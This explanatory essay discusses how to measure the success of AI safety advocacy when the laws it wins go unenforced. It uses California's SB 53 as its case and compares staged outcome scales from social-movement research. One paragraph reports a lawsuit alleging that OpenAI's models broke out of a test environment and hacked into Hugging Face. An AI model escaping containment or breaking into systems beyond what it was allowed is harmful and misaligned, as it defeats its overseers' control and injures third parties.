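# How to measure the success of AI safety advocacy when the laws it wins are not enforced

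## What a campaign wins when a law passes

AI safety advocacy is organised work to persuade governments and companies to guard against serious harm from artificial intelligence. Advocates draft bills, brief legislators, talk to journalists and press companies for public promises. Donors, boards and rival campaigns eventually ask whether the work succeeded, and the usual answer is a list of laws passed and promises obtained. That list can mislead when nobody enforces the laws. A legislature can create a duty without giving any official the money or staff to check whether companies meet it.

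### The basic terms

Advocacy is any attempt to influence a decision that somebody else has the power to make. Enactment is the point at which a bill becomes law. Enforcement means finding breaches of a duty and imposing consequences for them. It counts as funded enforcement when a named body has the legal powers, staff and money to do it. Compliance is doing what the text of the law requires. Changed practice is a difference between what an institution routinely does and what it would have done without the law. Reduced risk, which most AI safety campaigns ultimately want, is a lower chance of harm, or less harm when something goes wrong.

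These can be very different. Suppose a state requires every company that trains large AI models to publish a safety plan and follow it.

The governor signs the bill, but the legislature sets aside no money for it. The law is enacted but not enforced, because no official reads the plans companies post or notices which companies never posted one.

Suppose the legislature then funds a small office to enforce the law, and the office fines a company that has posted nothing. The law is now being enforced, but the company pays the fine and still does not comply, because it has worked out that disclosure would cost more.

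Another company posts its plan on time and follows it exactly. The plan describes tests its engineers were already running and would have kept running anyway, so the company complies fully without changing its practice.

At another company, the law does change practice. Engineers who used to release models untested now spend two weeks before each release checking whether the model can help someone build a biological weapon. But by then the company's own staff have been using the model for months, with access to dangerous files. Trouble is most likely to start during that internal use, so the main risk is about the same as before the law.

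Companies can also change their practices without enforcement. A company may obey an unenforced law because its lawyers insist or its customers ask for proof. It may start testing while a bill is pending and continue after the bill fails. So a grader cannot assume that enforcement caused a change in practice, or that a signed law will lead to one.

### California's SB 53

One real law, California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53), comes close to the invented duty. Governor Gavin Newsom signed it on 29 September 2025, and its duties began on 1 January 2026 (CalMatters, 2025). It applies to frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable AI models (the law sets the threshold at 10^26 computing operations). The largest of them must write, publish and follow a framework that describes how they assess and limit catastrophic risk. All frontier developers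 must publish a report with each new model and tell the state about critical safety incidents, and they may not punish employees who report serious dangers. The Office of Senate Floor Analyses, which prepares neutral summaries for senators, lists three sponsors in *SB 53* (2025): Encode, a youth-founded group that campaigns on AI; Secure AI Project, which works on policy for advanced models; and Economic Security California Action, which works mainly on economic policy.

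Enactment and its exact date are therefore certain, but the later stages are harder to assess. The bill appropriated no money, although the state's Department of Justice had said that it could implement the bill only with extra funding. In September 2026 the Midas Project, a watchdog group that had supported the bill, said that OpenAI had failed to publish risk assessments it had committed to publishing. *OpenAI may have violated California's AI safety law with latest model releases* (Forlini, 2026) reported this as a possible breach of SB 53. A grader should record the claim as an allegation by an interested party.

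Two months later, on 16 November 2026, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI over an attack in July in which its models broke out of a test environment and hacked into Hugging Face, another AI company. A hurried grader could easily mistake this for enforcement of SB 53, since only the attorney general can sue for penalties under that act (Public.Law, *Business and Professions Code section 22757.15*). But *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public by building AI* (Los Angeles Times, 2026) reports claims under public nuisance and a law against unfair or fraudulent business practices, neither of which depends on SB 53. The suit is strong evidence that the attorney general is willing to take a frontier developer to court, but it would count as enforcement of SB 53 only if the complaint also pleaded a breach of that act.

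### Why the counting tends to stop at enactment

The signing of a law has a date and a public announcement. *Governor Newsom signs SB 53, advancing California's world-leading artificial intelligence industry* (2025), which the California Governor's Office published on the day of the signing, quotes the governor and the bill's author and lists benefits under headings such as "Transparency" and "Accountability". Every benefit listed is a provision of the act, because there were no results to report on the first day. A campaign will copy this announcement into its annual report, but no official publishes a matching one two years later to say which provisions were put into practice.

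Enactment also leaves a paper trail that makes credit look easy. The Senate analysis names the sponsors, lists more than forty other supporting organisations and records the Assembly vote of 45 to 7. A funder can match a grant to a name on that page in a minute. (Whether the named group made the difference is a much harder matter.)

Less evidence is available after that, in SB 53's case partly by design. Under the act, reproduced in the AGORA archive of AI laws as *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), the state's public records law does not apply to incident reports, employees' reports or companies' summaries of the risks from internal use of their models. The Office of Emergency Services, which receives the incident reports, must produce annual anonymised summaries only from 1 January 2027, fifteen months after the signing. There are decent reasons for the secrecy, including trade secrets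 and security. But it makes the most visible result also the earliest one the grader can see, and a grant report may be due before there is anything else to put in it.

In *Where and How Do Movements Matter?* (2006), Johnson, Agnone and McCarthy complained that scholars, too, had a "nearly exclusive focus" on the passage of laws when they studied the political results of social movements. They called passage the final and most visible outcome of political action. Their own study covered the American environmental movement from 1961 to 1990. They counted the congressional hearings on the environment and the environmental laws passed each year, and compared these counts with the number of national environmental organisations, public opinion, the balance of the parties, and 482 protests, lawsuits, press statements and similar events reported in the *New York Times*. Congress held more hearings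 when the movement was stronger and more active. They found no direct effect of the movement's activities on the number of laws, but years with more hearings tended to produce more laws. More laws also tended to pass when levels of protest and inside lobbying were both high.

A campaign that has won only hearings can cite this finding with some justification. But Johnson and his co-authors extended the analysis only backward from enactment, to the setting of the agenda, and still treated the passage of laws as the end of the process. In their historical background, they note that during the 1980s Congress kept paying fairly high attention to the environment while the federal machinery for enforcing environmental laws was losing money and powers. Counting hearings or laws would miss that loss, because a law adds one to the total whether or not there are inspectors to enforce it.

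Professional evaluators of advocacy have made a similar complaint. *Beyond the Win* (Stachowiak, Robles and colleagues, 2016) was written for a project that drew lessons from campaigns backed by American foundations. It argues that evaluators had put most of their effort into spelling out how a campaign expects to change policy and finding interim results to check along the way, and that this drew attention to agenda setting, policy drafting and adoption, and away from implementation. A simpler reason it gives is that advocates feel their work has succeeded when they see years of effort written into law, although the paper argues that the win "is just the beginning".

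The researchers' evidence is thin, since they interviewed only eleven people from nine organisations that carry out or fund advocacy. They had expected advocates to describe themselves as watchdogs over implementation, but almost all the interviewees disliked the word because they needed good relations with the agencies and thought of a watchdog as an adversary. If that attitude is common, the people best placed to notice that a law is not being enforced have a reason not to say so loudly.

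### Three questions that a grade can answer

Much of the confusion about whether a campaign "worked" comes from treating three questions as one: whether the campaign got what it asked for, whether anyone changed their behaviour, and whether the change was good for society. Each question needs its own evidence, and a single grade is nearly useless unless readers know which question it refers to.

Whether a campaign got what it asked for depends on which request the grader compares the law with. In 2024 Senator Scott Wiener, who later wrote SB 53, carried a stronger bill, SB 1047. It would have required safety protocols before training, shutdown mechanisms and outside audits, barred the release of models that posed an unreasonable risk of catastrophe, and created a state board to oversee these rules. Governor Newsom vetoed it and convened a group of experts, and SB 53 adopted some of their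 recommendations. Compared with SB 1047, SB 53 requires disclosure but leaves out the board, the compulsory audits and the power to stop a release.

The law does much better, though still not perfectly, when measured against what its sponsors wanted in 2025. Their letter of support describes a bill that would let the attorney general update by regulation which developers it covers. The enacted text instead has a state department recommend changes to the legislature. *California's AI Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish Line* (Winshell, 2025) reported that the bill was weaker after lobbying by the technology industry, and *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* (Winshell, 2025) found that late amendments had narrowed the group of employees it protects. A grader who chooses the standard after the vote will be tempted to choose the text that passed, which guarantees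 a perfect score. It is safer to take the request from a document that the campaign wrote before the bargaining began.

Measuring whether a law changed how companies and agencies behave requires a comparison with what they would have done if it had failed. For SB 53, the obvious worry is that companies were already doing most of what the law requires. The sponsors said as much to win votes, calling the requirements "minimal compared to what companies are already voluntarily doing" in their letter. The legislature's findings at the start of the act record that the major developers had already begun publishing safety frameworks, and *What is California's AI safety law?*, from Brookings, describes much of the law as codifying what they already claimed to do.

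That counts heavily against SB 53 on this question, but it doesn't settle it. In the same finding, the legislature adds that not all developers reported consistently or in enough detail, so the law may have improved reporting by those that lagged. Companies that publish voluntarily can also stop when publishing becomes awkward. If the law preserves a practice that competition would otherwise have ended, it has changed practice by the definition used here, even though the company's conduct looks the same before and after. Conduct would also look the same if the law had no effect, so distinguishing the two cases requires evidence of what the company would have done without the law.

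Judging whether the change was good for society requires weighing costs, side effects and values. SB 53 sets no particular standards for the disclosures, according to a California State Assembly committee analysis. Developers have to explain whether and how they manage catastrophic risk, so a company could comply by publishing a weak framework and following it. Because it can be penalized for breaking its own framework, it has some incentive to promise little. The legislature seems to have understood the law's limits, since it wrote in the findings that collective safety would depend in part on developers taking due care.

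The best case for SB 53 rests more on what the state can learn from it than on what it forces companies to do today. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi 2026), by a writing group convened by the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, treats the law as a way to gather evidence about AI risks for later policy, and notes that it has already inspired similar frameworks in New York and Illinois. On that view, modest disclosures could be valuable, provided that they contain real information and someone in government reads them. However, Brookings reports worries that companies will organise themselves to stay just under the law's thresholds, and that investors will see compliance costs spread to smaller firms. A law can also change what companies do in ways that make the public less safe, for example if a company stops inviting outside researchers to test its models because its lawyers fear having to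 disclose the findings.

Knowing that a campaign got what it asked for does not answer either of the other two questions. Stachowiak and her co-authors describe state advocates who won $70,000, late in a legislative session, to help start summer meal programmes for children. The advocates did not closely monitor the education agency as it wrote the grant rules, and the rules came out badly. School districts could claim only half the cost of kitchen equipment that they would also use during the school year, and many applicants found the fund hard to use. The advocates got the money they had asked for, and few people would call their aim a bad one, but the effect was small.

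The grading also does not depend on which side the grader is on. A staged scale, an ordered list of results from attention to changed practice, records how far a campaign has moved things towards its own goal, which can be to stop a law. *Beyond the Win* counts blocking a policy, or keeping an existing one, as a victory that can matter as much as a new law, and warns that the side that loses in the legislature often keeps fighting while agencies write the rules. The Senate analysis lists eight business groups against SB 53, including the California Chamber of Commerce and the trade association TechNet. For opponents of frontier AI regulation, the veto of SB 1047 was a win, the signing of SB 53 was a loss, and each softening amendment along the way was a small gain. If the state then gave the attorney general no money to apply the act, opponents could fairly record that as a success too, in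 the same year that the sponsors counted the signing as a success.

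## The staged scales and how to choose among them

A staged scale can record both the signing of SB 53, which its sponsors counted as a success, and the missing money, which its opponents could count as a success of their own. Sociologists and political scientists have built such scales since the 1970s, mostly to study protest movements and pressure groups, and a grader can apply most of them to AI safety campaigns with little change. The scales have broadly similar stages up to the passage of a law but differ in what comes afterwards, and some have no stage for a law that nobody enforces.

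### Recognition and gains

The simplest scale comes from *The Strategy of Social Protest* (1975), the sociologist William Gamson's study of 53 American protest groups active between 1800 and 1945. The scale has two measures, acceptance and new advantages. A group wins acceptance when its opponents come to treat it as "a valid spokesman for a legitimate set of interests". It wins new advantages when the people it works for gain something during the challenge or its aftermath.

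*The outcomes of social movements* (Giugni, 1994) lists four possible outcomes from combining the two measures. The outcome is a full response if the group wins both acceptance from its opponents and new advantages for its beneficiaries, pre-emption if it wins only the advantages, co-optation if it wins only acceptance, and collapse if it wins neither.

Campaigns against companies risk co-optation. An AI company can invite its critics onto an advisory council, listen to them and change nothing. The seat counts as acceptance on Gamson's scale, and the campaign will probably list it as a win, but it remains co-optation until the people the campaign works for benefit from it.

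Evidence of acceptance is fairly easy to find in negotiations, advisory seats and formal recognition. New advantages are harder to grade, because the grader needs to know what the beneficiaries had before and after. Gamson scored both as yes or no. In a chapter of *The Politics of Social Protest* (Jenkins and Klandermans, 1995), Paul Burstein, Rachel Einwohner and Jocelyn Hollander explain that he had little earlier work to guide him in comparing groups with such different aims, and that he hoped others would refine his measures. Twenty years later, they found that hardly anyone had. According to Giugni, other critics disliked his choice of indicators and complained that he had not separated actual from perceived success.

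Still, the two measures seem to measure different things. In Gamson's data, larger groups won acceptance more easily, but size had little effect on whether they changed policy. "New advantages" is a weak measure for unenforced laws because its definition is so broad that a signed law and a safer world might both count.

### Following a demand through government

Paul Schumaker published a more detailed scale in the same year as Gamson. It describes how a political system responds to a protest group, in five stages. Burstein and his co-authors set out his definitions and add an example for most of them:

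- Access: officials are willing to hear the group. Its members testify at a legislative hearing or submit a brief to a court.
- Agenda: officials take up the demand. A legislator introduces the bill that the group wanted.
- Policy: officials adopt a policy that matches the demand, usually by passing a law.
- Output: officials put the policy into effect. An agency enforces the law in the way the group wanted.
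- Impact: the government's actions relieve the grievance that started the protest.

Output and impact are easy to confuse. *Was It Worth the Effort?* (Giugni, 1998) reviews research on the 1960s riots in American cities that illustrates the difference. Jennings compared states over time and found some evidence that welfare rolls grew more where there had been more riots. That is an output, since officials were paying benefits to more people. Berkowitz compared neighbourhoods between 1960 and 1970 and found no sign of an impact, since those with riots had improved no more than the rest.

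These two studies measured different places in different ways, and rioters do not submit a list of demands, so the findings should not be combined into a single account. They do show why a grader needs to measure both things. A third study, by Welch, found that the riots led cities to spend more, but much more of the increase went to controlling and punishing rioters than to helping them, so graders should be cautious about using budgets as evidence of output.

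An unenforced law fails between policy and output, after the legislature has passed it but before any agency has acted on it. A grader who skips output and measures only impact cannot tell a law that nobody tried to enforce from one that officials enforced for years without effect. This matters because the untried law may only need money and staff, while the ineffective one probably needs rewriting. Burstein and his co-authors call it a symbolic victory when a law passes but nobody enforces it, and they see separating such victories from real social change as a main reason to use the longer scale.

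Their chapter is somewhat unclear about what counts as an impact. Schumaker defines it as relief of the grievance, but the chapter's example is a law having its intended consequences. For SB 53, the second could happen without the first. If every large developer published an honest and detailed safety framework, the act would have achieved much of its stated aims, but the frameworks might do little to prevent a catastrophe, which was the sponsors' underlying worry. A grader who uses this stage should write down which meaning applies before looking at any evidence.

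Burstein, Einwohner and Hollander add a sixth kind of response, called structural, which they take from the political scientist Herbert Kitschelt. It covers changes to the political system that give a movement, and often everyone else, a better chance of influence later. When the United States abolished the literacy tests that had kept Black citizens from voting, less-educated white citizens also found it easier to vote. When some groups won broader rights to sue in federal court, many others could use those rights too. Creating a new agency can also be structural if it changes the rules about who may take part in decisions.

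They suggest that the stages represent increasing success, although they set structural success somewhat apart. They think it plausible that each stage takes more resources than the one before, but their more useful point is that each takes different resources. Disruptive protest may be enough to get a demand onto the agenda, or even into law. Getting the law enforced may take lawyers, technical experts and people to monitor the agency. This makes sense if, as they argue, success is a kind of bargain in which a group's power depends on what its target needs. A legislator may need votes or good publicity, but these are of little use to a civil servant who needs more engineers.

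This is more reasoning than tested fact. Most of the studies they reviewed looked at whether policy changed, fewer looked at access, and very few looked at agendas, outputs, impacts or structural change. A grader can use their stages as a sensible checklist, but nobody had shown that campaigns usually go through them in order.

### Influence beyond a single law

Many campaigns never win a law, and a scale built around legislation will make them all look like failures. *Social Movements and the Policy Process* (Rochon and Mazmanian, 1993) avoids this by distinguishing three arenas, so that a movement may succeed in one after failing in another: changing policy, gaining a part in the policy process, and changing social values.

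Rochon and Mazmanian compare two American movements. The nuclear freeze movement sought a policy change, asking the superpowers to stop adding to their nuclear arsenals, and did not get it. Environmentalists who wanted tighter control of hazardous waste gained a part in decisions about regulation and implementation, and influenced policy that way. Rochon and Mazmanian conclude that gaining access to the process is the most effective way to influence policy, because authorities are often more willing to let a group take part than to grant its demands.

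Two movements are weak evidence for such a general claim, and they differed in more than their access to officials. A decision about a waste site is surely easier to influence than a superpower's arms policy. But the argument does apply to laws like SB 53, which leave officials to work out many practical details after the signing. A campaign could gain more by helping decide what an incident report must contain than by winning another clause in the bill. To establish participation, a grader would look for places on official bodies and comments that an agency adopted. Establishing a change in values would take something like repeated opinion surveys over a much longer period.

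*Advocacy Organizations in the U.S. Political Process* (Andrews and Edwards, 2004) is broader. It reviews research on social movements, interest groups and nonprofit organisations, and sorts it into five dimensions of influence: setting the agenda, gaining access to decision-making, achieving favourable policies, monitoring and shaping implementation, and shifting the long-term priorities and resources of political institutions. It also describes what researchers have used as evidence for each dimension, and some of that evidence is weaker than campaigns tend to think.

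Researchers often measure the agenda by counting news stories. Danielian and Page studied 893 television stories about interest groups from 1969 to 1982 and found that citizen groups appeared almost as often as business groups (32% against 36.5%). However, citizen groups got most of their coverage by holding demonstrations, and the stories were mainly about the event, with little about the issue. A campaign can therefore get a lot of coverage without having explained its demands.

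Access is even easier to claim. In a survey of Washington-based interest groups, about 80% lobbied government agencies and 78% legislators, so a list of meetings hardly distinguishes a campaign from its rivals. Andrews and Edwards warn that measures of access cannot easily separate real influence from co-optation, the same problem as with the advisory council.

Research on whether advocacy produces favourable policies mostly examines legislators' votes, and finds modest effects at best. The results are more encouraging after enactment, where some studies of American states, counties and cities find that advocacy organisations play an important part in securing funding or enforcement. If that is right, a campaign may have its best chance of making a difference at this later stage, when most graders have stopped assessing it.

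How far advocates can shape implementation depends partly on how the government arranges it. In the American South, federal and local officials carried out school desegregation in a fairly closed process. The federal poverty programmes, however, set up community boards, which became places to fight over representation and racial inequality. Agencies sometimes want outside help. A 1970s study by Paul Sabatier described how the National Air Pollution Control Administration paid for local workshops on air quality because it wanted organised support for tougher enforcement. A small AI enforcement office facing large companies might also want such allies.

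The dimension of long-term priorities and resources is the hardest to use. Andrews and Edwards treat it as the accumulated result of the other four, discuss it only briefly, and give no test for when a campaign has reached it. Budgets and enforcement records over several years would be reasonable evidence, but a grader would have to decide how many years are enough.

### Campaigns that cross borders

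Most of the research behind these scales is about groups that want something from their own government. Margaret Keck and Kathryn Sikkink designed their five-stage scale for international networks of campaigners. They present it in *Activists Beyond Borders* (1998), which deals mainly with human rights, the environment and violence against women. A network first creates an issue and gets it onto agendas. It then influences what governments and international organisations say publicly about the issue (their "discursive positions"). After that it may change institutional procedures, then its target's policies, and finally the behaviour of states. The target can be a government, an international organisation such as the World Bank, or a company such as Nestlé, which faced a long boycott over its marketing of baby formula.

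Each stage calls for different evidence. Speeches and signed declarations show a public position, while a new reporting requirement or a permanent committee shows a change in procedure. A revised rulebook is evidence of policy, but only records of what officials do are evidence of behaviour.

This scale gives the most weight to words. Keck and Sikkink argue that public statements make a target easier to press later, because campaigners can point to the gap between what it promised and what it does. On this view an empty promise has some value, though much less than a kept one, and that value depends on somebody staying around to make the comparison.

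### The scales side by side

| Scale | Before a decision | The decision | A stage for enforcement? | Effects | A stage for lasting institutional change? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gamson | Acceptance | New advantages, if a law counts as one | No | New advantages | No |
| Schumaker | Access, agenda | Policy | Yes: output | Impact | No |
| Burstein and co-authors | Access, agenda | Policy | Yes: output | Impact | Yes: structural |
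| Rochon and Mazmanian | Participation in the process | Policy | No, though participation can continue into it | Social values | No |
| Andrews and Edwards | Agenda, access | Favourable policies | Yes: implementation | None | Yes: long-term priorities and resources |
| Keck and Sikkink | Agenda, public positions | Procedures, policy of the target | Partly, under state behaviour | State behaviour | Partly, under procedures |

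The entries for enforcement measure different things. Schumaker's output stage concerns what the authorities do, while the implementation dimension in Andrews and Edwards concerns how much the advocates influence what the authorities do. If an agency enforces a law vigorously for reasons of its own, the campaign has reached Schumaker's output stage but may have had no influence over implementation.

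Burstein and his co-authors also differ from Andrews and Edwards on lasting change. They focus mainly on rules about who can take part, such as the right to vote or to sue, while Andrews and Edwards focus on institutions' priorities and spending. An agency could double its AI budget for ten years without giving outsiders any new rights, or grant new rights and then lose its budget.

### One law on every scale

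An invented case makes the consequences clearer. A state requires frontier developers to report serious safety incidents to a public office. The campaign behind the law had asked for exactly this, and its leaders testified at the hearings and helped to draft the bill. The governor signed it, but the legislature gave the office no staff for the work. Eighteen months after the duty began, newspapers have described two incidents that plainly meet the law's definition, and the office has not received a single report. (The newspaper stories matter, because otherwise an empty file might only mean that nothing had gone wrong.)

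On Gamson's scale the campaign has won acceptance, since legislators worked with it on the text. The rest of the grade depends on whether the law itself counts as a new advantage. If it does, the result is a full response, the best on the scale. But if the advantage was supposed to be information about dangerous incidents, the result is co-optation, because the public has received none.

Schumaker's scale gives a steadier answer. The campaign has achieved access, agenda and policy but not output or impact, so the grader can see that the trouble begins with the unstaffed office. Adding the structural category doesn't change the result, because the law did not affect anyone's ability to take part. If the law had also allowed citizens to sue companies for failing to report, the campaign could claim a structural gain even if no reports had been filed.

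The campaign does rather well in Rochon and Mazmanian's three arenas. It changed policy, and it took part in the process while the bill was under consideration. Whether it still takes part depends on what officials have allowed it to do since the signing. Its effect on social values is unknown. The missing reports do not count directly against the campaign in any of these arenas.

A grader using Andrews and Edwards's scale would credit the campaign with influencing the agenda, gaining access and winning a favourable policy, but not yet with influencing implementation. If the campaign persuaded the office to publish a reporting form and a deadline, it would begin to influence implementation even before any reports arrived, though it would still not have reached Schumaker's output stage.

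The campaign's result on Keck and Sikkink's five stages depends on who the target is. If the target is the state, the campaign has reached four stages by putting the issue on the agenda, changing the state's public position, and obtaining a new procedure and a new policy. It has not reached the fifth, a change in the state's behaviour. If the real targets are the companies, the campaign may have reached only the agenda-setting stage, because the companies have not changed their policies and may never have said that they agree with the law.

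Graders can therefore read the same facts as anything from complete success to co-optation. Some of this disagreement would disappear if they fixed the demand and the target in advance. Burstein and his co-authors recommend using an organisation's publicly stated aims, partly because researchers can date them and track how they change. That would settle the argument about new advantages if the campaign had written that it wanted officials to receive incident reports, not just that it wanted a law.

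Reaching three stages out of five does not mean 60% success, since the stages may differ in value and difficulty. Turning them into a score requires further rules, such as those in the consultancy Redstone's framework, which has three stages and nine conditions.

SB 53 poses an extra problem because its incident reports are confidential. Until the state publishes its first anonymised summary, outsiders cannot tell whether any reports have been filed, so the accurate entry for that part of the act is "not known" rather than "failure".

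### Which scale suits which campaign

Schumaker's stages are the best starting point for grading a statute. They separate a law's passage, enforcement and result, so a grader can say where it has stalled. Their main defect is that they describe only how the authorities respond. If a safety law works, it does so by changing what companies do, and Schumaker has no stage for that change between the agency's action and the relief of the grievance.

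Company pledges need a different scale because they may not involve a legislature or enforcement agency. Giugni gives an example from 1995, when Shell announced plans to destroy the Brent Spar, a disused oil rig in the North Sea. Greenpeace called for a boycott, sales fell, especially in Germany, and Shell dropped the plan within weeks. Giugni adds that someone else, perhaps a politician, could have influenced the decision. On a scale that counts only how a government responds to a group's demands, Greenpeace's campaign could have scored zero.

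Keck and Sikkink's stages fit such cases better if the grader extends the last one from states to companies. A pledge to test AI models before release begins as a public position. It becomes company policy when managers write it into the rules for approving releases. Behaviour changes when staff follow those rules, even when a rival has just released a better model. The scale makes it hard to mistake a press release for a change in policy or behaviour.

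A campaign for a new agency should be graded on both the structural category from Burstein and his co-authors and the long-term priorities and resources category from Andrews and Edwards, because either alone would be too generous. The state board proposed in SB 1047, Senator Wiener's vetoed bill, would have been a new institution. A grader would still have needed to check whether outsiders had gained a right to bring evidence to it and, later, whether legislatures had kept funding it.

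The remaining scales have narrower uses. Gamson's measures suit a young organisation for which acceptance by officials and companies is still a large part of the goal. Rochon and Mazmanian's arenas are useful after a defeat. Before judging the campaign for SB 1047 a failure because the bill was vetoed, for example, a grader could reasonably ask how involved its supporters were in the expert group that helped to shape SB 53.

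### A working sequence for laws with doubtful enforcement

No single scale covers a law's course from public attention to a company's lasting conduct. Combining the scales gives seven stages: agenda, access, enactment, enforcement capacity, compliance, changed practice and durability. None of the scholars proposed the sequence in this form, and nobody has tested it as a whole.

| Stage | What a grader looks for | Where it comes from |
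|---|---|---|
| Agenda | Officials take up the problem in a hearing, a bill or a formal consultation | Schumaker; Andrews and Edwards, who put it first |
| Access | Decision-makers give the campaign a real part in their work | Gamson's acceptance; Rochon and Mazmanian on participation |
| Enactment | The bill becomes law | Schumaker's policy stage |
| Enforcement capacity | A named body has the legal powers, staff and money to find breaches and act on them | Part of Schumaker's output; Andrews and Edwards on resources |
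| Compliance | Companies do what the text requires | Keck and Sikkink on behaviour, extended to companies |
| Changed practice | Companies routinely do something they would not have done without the law | The same, with a comparison added |
| Durability | The capacity and the practice survive new budgets, new officials and fading attention | The structural kind in Burstein and co-authors; Andrews and Edwards on long-term priorities |

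Schumaker puts access before agenda, while the sequence follows Andrews and Edwards in putting agenda first. The order matters little because either can come first. A frightening incident may prompt a bill before any legislator has heard of the campaign, and a well-connected group may have access for years before its issue attracts attention. Campaigns can also reach later stages out of order, so the grader should mark each stage separately and not assume that a campaign that reached a late stage also reached all the earlier ones.

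A larger change is to split Schumaker's output stage into enforcement capacity and enforcement. Capacity gets its own stage because the number of penalties is a poor guide to whether a law has force. A competent office may impose no fines in a year when every company obeys, or may correct most breaches with a letter. If the office has staff, money and clear evidence of a breach and still does nothing, the grader should record that the campaign has won capacity but not enforcement.

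The sequence has no stage for impact because prevented disasters are hard to observe. Suppose that the chance of an AI catastrophe is 1% a year and a law cuts it in half. The chance of getting through five years unharmed would rise from about 95% to about 97.5%. Five quiet years would be likely either way, so a grader could learn almost nothing from them about whether the law had worked, even though halving the risk would be an enormous achievement. Changed practice is usually the last result that anyone can observe within a few years. Whether the new practice makes people safer is a separate judgement that depends on technical evidence about the practice itself.

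Durability is included because governments and companies can withdraw their concessions. Frances Fox Piven and Richard Cloward argued that American governments expanded welfare during periods of unrest and usually cut it back once the unrest had subsided. Giugni describes a long and inconclusive dispute about their theory. The weakening of federal environmental enforcement in the 1980s, which Johnson and colleagues mention, is an example that does not depend on the theory. A reasonable minimum would be that the office and the practice have lasted through one new budget and one change of the official in charge.

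On this sequence, SB 53 has clearly reached the agenda, access and enactment stages. Its enforcement capacity is incomplete because the act gave the attorney general powers without new money. Compliance and changed practice are open questions, and it is too early to judge durability.

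## Checking whether a law can be enforced

A grader can judge enforcement capacity before any company has obeyed or broken a law, because most of the evidence is in public documents: the statute, the analyses that legislative staff write before each vote, and the budget. Six questions are enough for most laws.

| Question | Where the answer is | What can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| What is the duty? | The operative sections of the enacted text | The findings at the start of the act, or a press release |
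| Which companies and events does it cover? | The definitions | A summary of an earlier draft |
| Who can detect a breach? | The sections on reporting, audits, inspections and whistleblowers | Companies' own accounts of their compliance |
| Who can act on a breach? | The enforcement section | A list of every agency the act mentions |
| How large is the penalty next to the company's revenue? | The penalty clause and the company's accounts | The maximum penalty on its own |
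| What staff and money does the enforcer have? | The enacted budget | A cost estimate or a governor's proposal |

The order matters because a bad answer to an early question can make the later ones irrelevant. For example, if the law doesn't require a company to report an event, even a well-staffed office cannot punish the company for failing to report it.

### What SB 53 requires, and from whom

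SB 53 contains several duties, and the answers differ between them. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection listed the duties in its analysis of the September 2025 text. Large frontier developers, those with more than $500 million in annual revenue, must review their safety frameworks every year and publish any material change within 30 days, with a justification. With each new model, they must summarise their assessments of catastrophic risk and say how far outside evaluators took part. Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule they choose, they must also send the Office of Emergency Services a confidential summary of any assessment of the risks from using their models internally.

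Frontier developers of any size must report critical safety incidents to that office within 15 days. If someone is in imminent danger, developers have 24 hours to tell a suitable authority, such as the police. They may not make materially false statements about catastrophic risk, although the act exempts reasonable statements made in good faith.

Developers below the revenue threshold must also publish a basic report on each model that gives its release date, languages, intended uses and a way to contact the company. But the penalty clause, section 22757.15 of California's Business and Professions Code, applies only to large frontier developers. A smaller company that hides an incident breaks the law without risking the act's civil penalty. This gap is easy to miss because the duties and the penalty are in different sections.

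The revenue line, which legislators raised from $100 million to $500 million late in the process, was controversial. The Assembly floor analysis quotes a joint letter from the California Chamber of Commerce and two technology trade associations, which objected that small companies can also build dangerous models and gave the Chinese company DeepSeek as an example. Although large companies have an obvious interest in seeing their smaller rivals regulated too, the governor's expert group had given the same warning. The legislature also acknowledged in its findings, in the copy kept by ETO AGORA, that smaller developers may pose catastrophic risks in future and need further legislation.

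### Who would notice a breach

Anyone can check whether a company has put a framework on its website, but outsiders will find it much harder to check whether the company's engineers follow it. Companies may also redact what they publish to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity or public safety, though they must keep the full version for five years, which would help a later investigation.

The Office of Emergency Services (Cal OES) has built the reporting channel that the act requires. Cal OES's *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (TFAIA)* links to a portal where developers and the public can confidentially report incidents, and developers can send summaries of internal risks. The office must review developers' incident reports and may review the public's. The committee's list of the office's powers does not include inspecting a company, testing a model or demanding documents,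 so the office depends heavily on companies to report their own failures.

The committee's chair, Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, seems to have had the same difficulty. In August 2026, seven months after the duties began, she told a hearing that it was "unclear to date if anyone is actually complying with SB 53", according to Mission Local, a San Francisco news site. Her remark suggests that even a well-placed legislator could not tell whether companies were complying, though it is not evidence that they were breaking the law.

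Stanford Law School's *California's "Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act" Gap Analysis* (2026) is more critical. It finds that SB 53 aligns only partially or vaguely with a set of principles for AI regulation, because the principles call for verified compliance and the act "merely provides disclosure of intentions". The point about verification is fair, but the quotation understates the act, which also requires large developers to follow their frameworks and publish summaries of their risk assessment results.

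Employees are best placed to notice a breach. The act protects those whose work involves assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents if they report a violation or a serious danger to the attorney general, a federal authority or a suitable person inside the company. Large developers must also set up an anonymous internal channel and send monthly updates to anyone who reports through it. Legislators removed contractors from these protections. An engineer from another team who discovers a violation would have to rely on California's older whistleblower law, which covers reports of illegal conduct but may not help someone who reports a danger that breaks no law.

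### Who can act, and what a breach would cost

The Office of Emergency Services can pass reports on to other authorities, but it cannot fine anyone. Only the attorney general can sue for penalties, so the act provides no other way to pursue a case that he decides not to bring.

The maximum penalty is $1 million per violation. That is 0.2% of annual revenue for a company that only just qualifies as large, but 0.005%, or about 26 minutes of revenue, for a company with annual revenue of $20 billion. The trade associations called the sum excessive for what might be a paperwork error and asked for at least 60 days to correct mistakes. It may be excessive for an error such as a missing contact address, but it would not by itself deter a very large company with a strong commercial reason to hide something.

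Several violations could cost a company more, and the total would depend heavily on whether a court counted a framework missing for ninety days as one violation or ninety. A lawsuit also brings bad publicity and forces the company to hand over documents, which executives may fear more than the fine.

### The money

The act itself appropriated nothing, so the evidence has to come from later budgets. The California Senate Committee on Budget and Fiscal Review's *Subcommittee No. 5 Agenda* (2026) for 5 March sets out what Governor Newsom requested for the financial year beginning in July 2026:

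| Agency | Positions for SB 53 | Money requested |
|---|---|---|
| Office of Emergency Services | 2 | $618,000 a year |
| Department of Justice, which the attorney general runs | 8 | $2.2 million in the first year, then $2.1 million a year |

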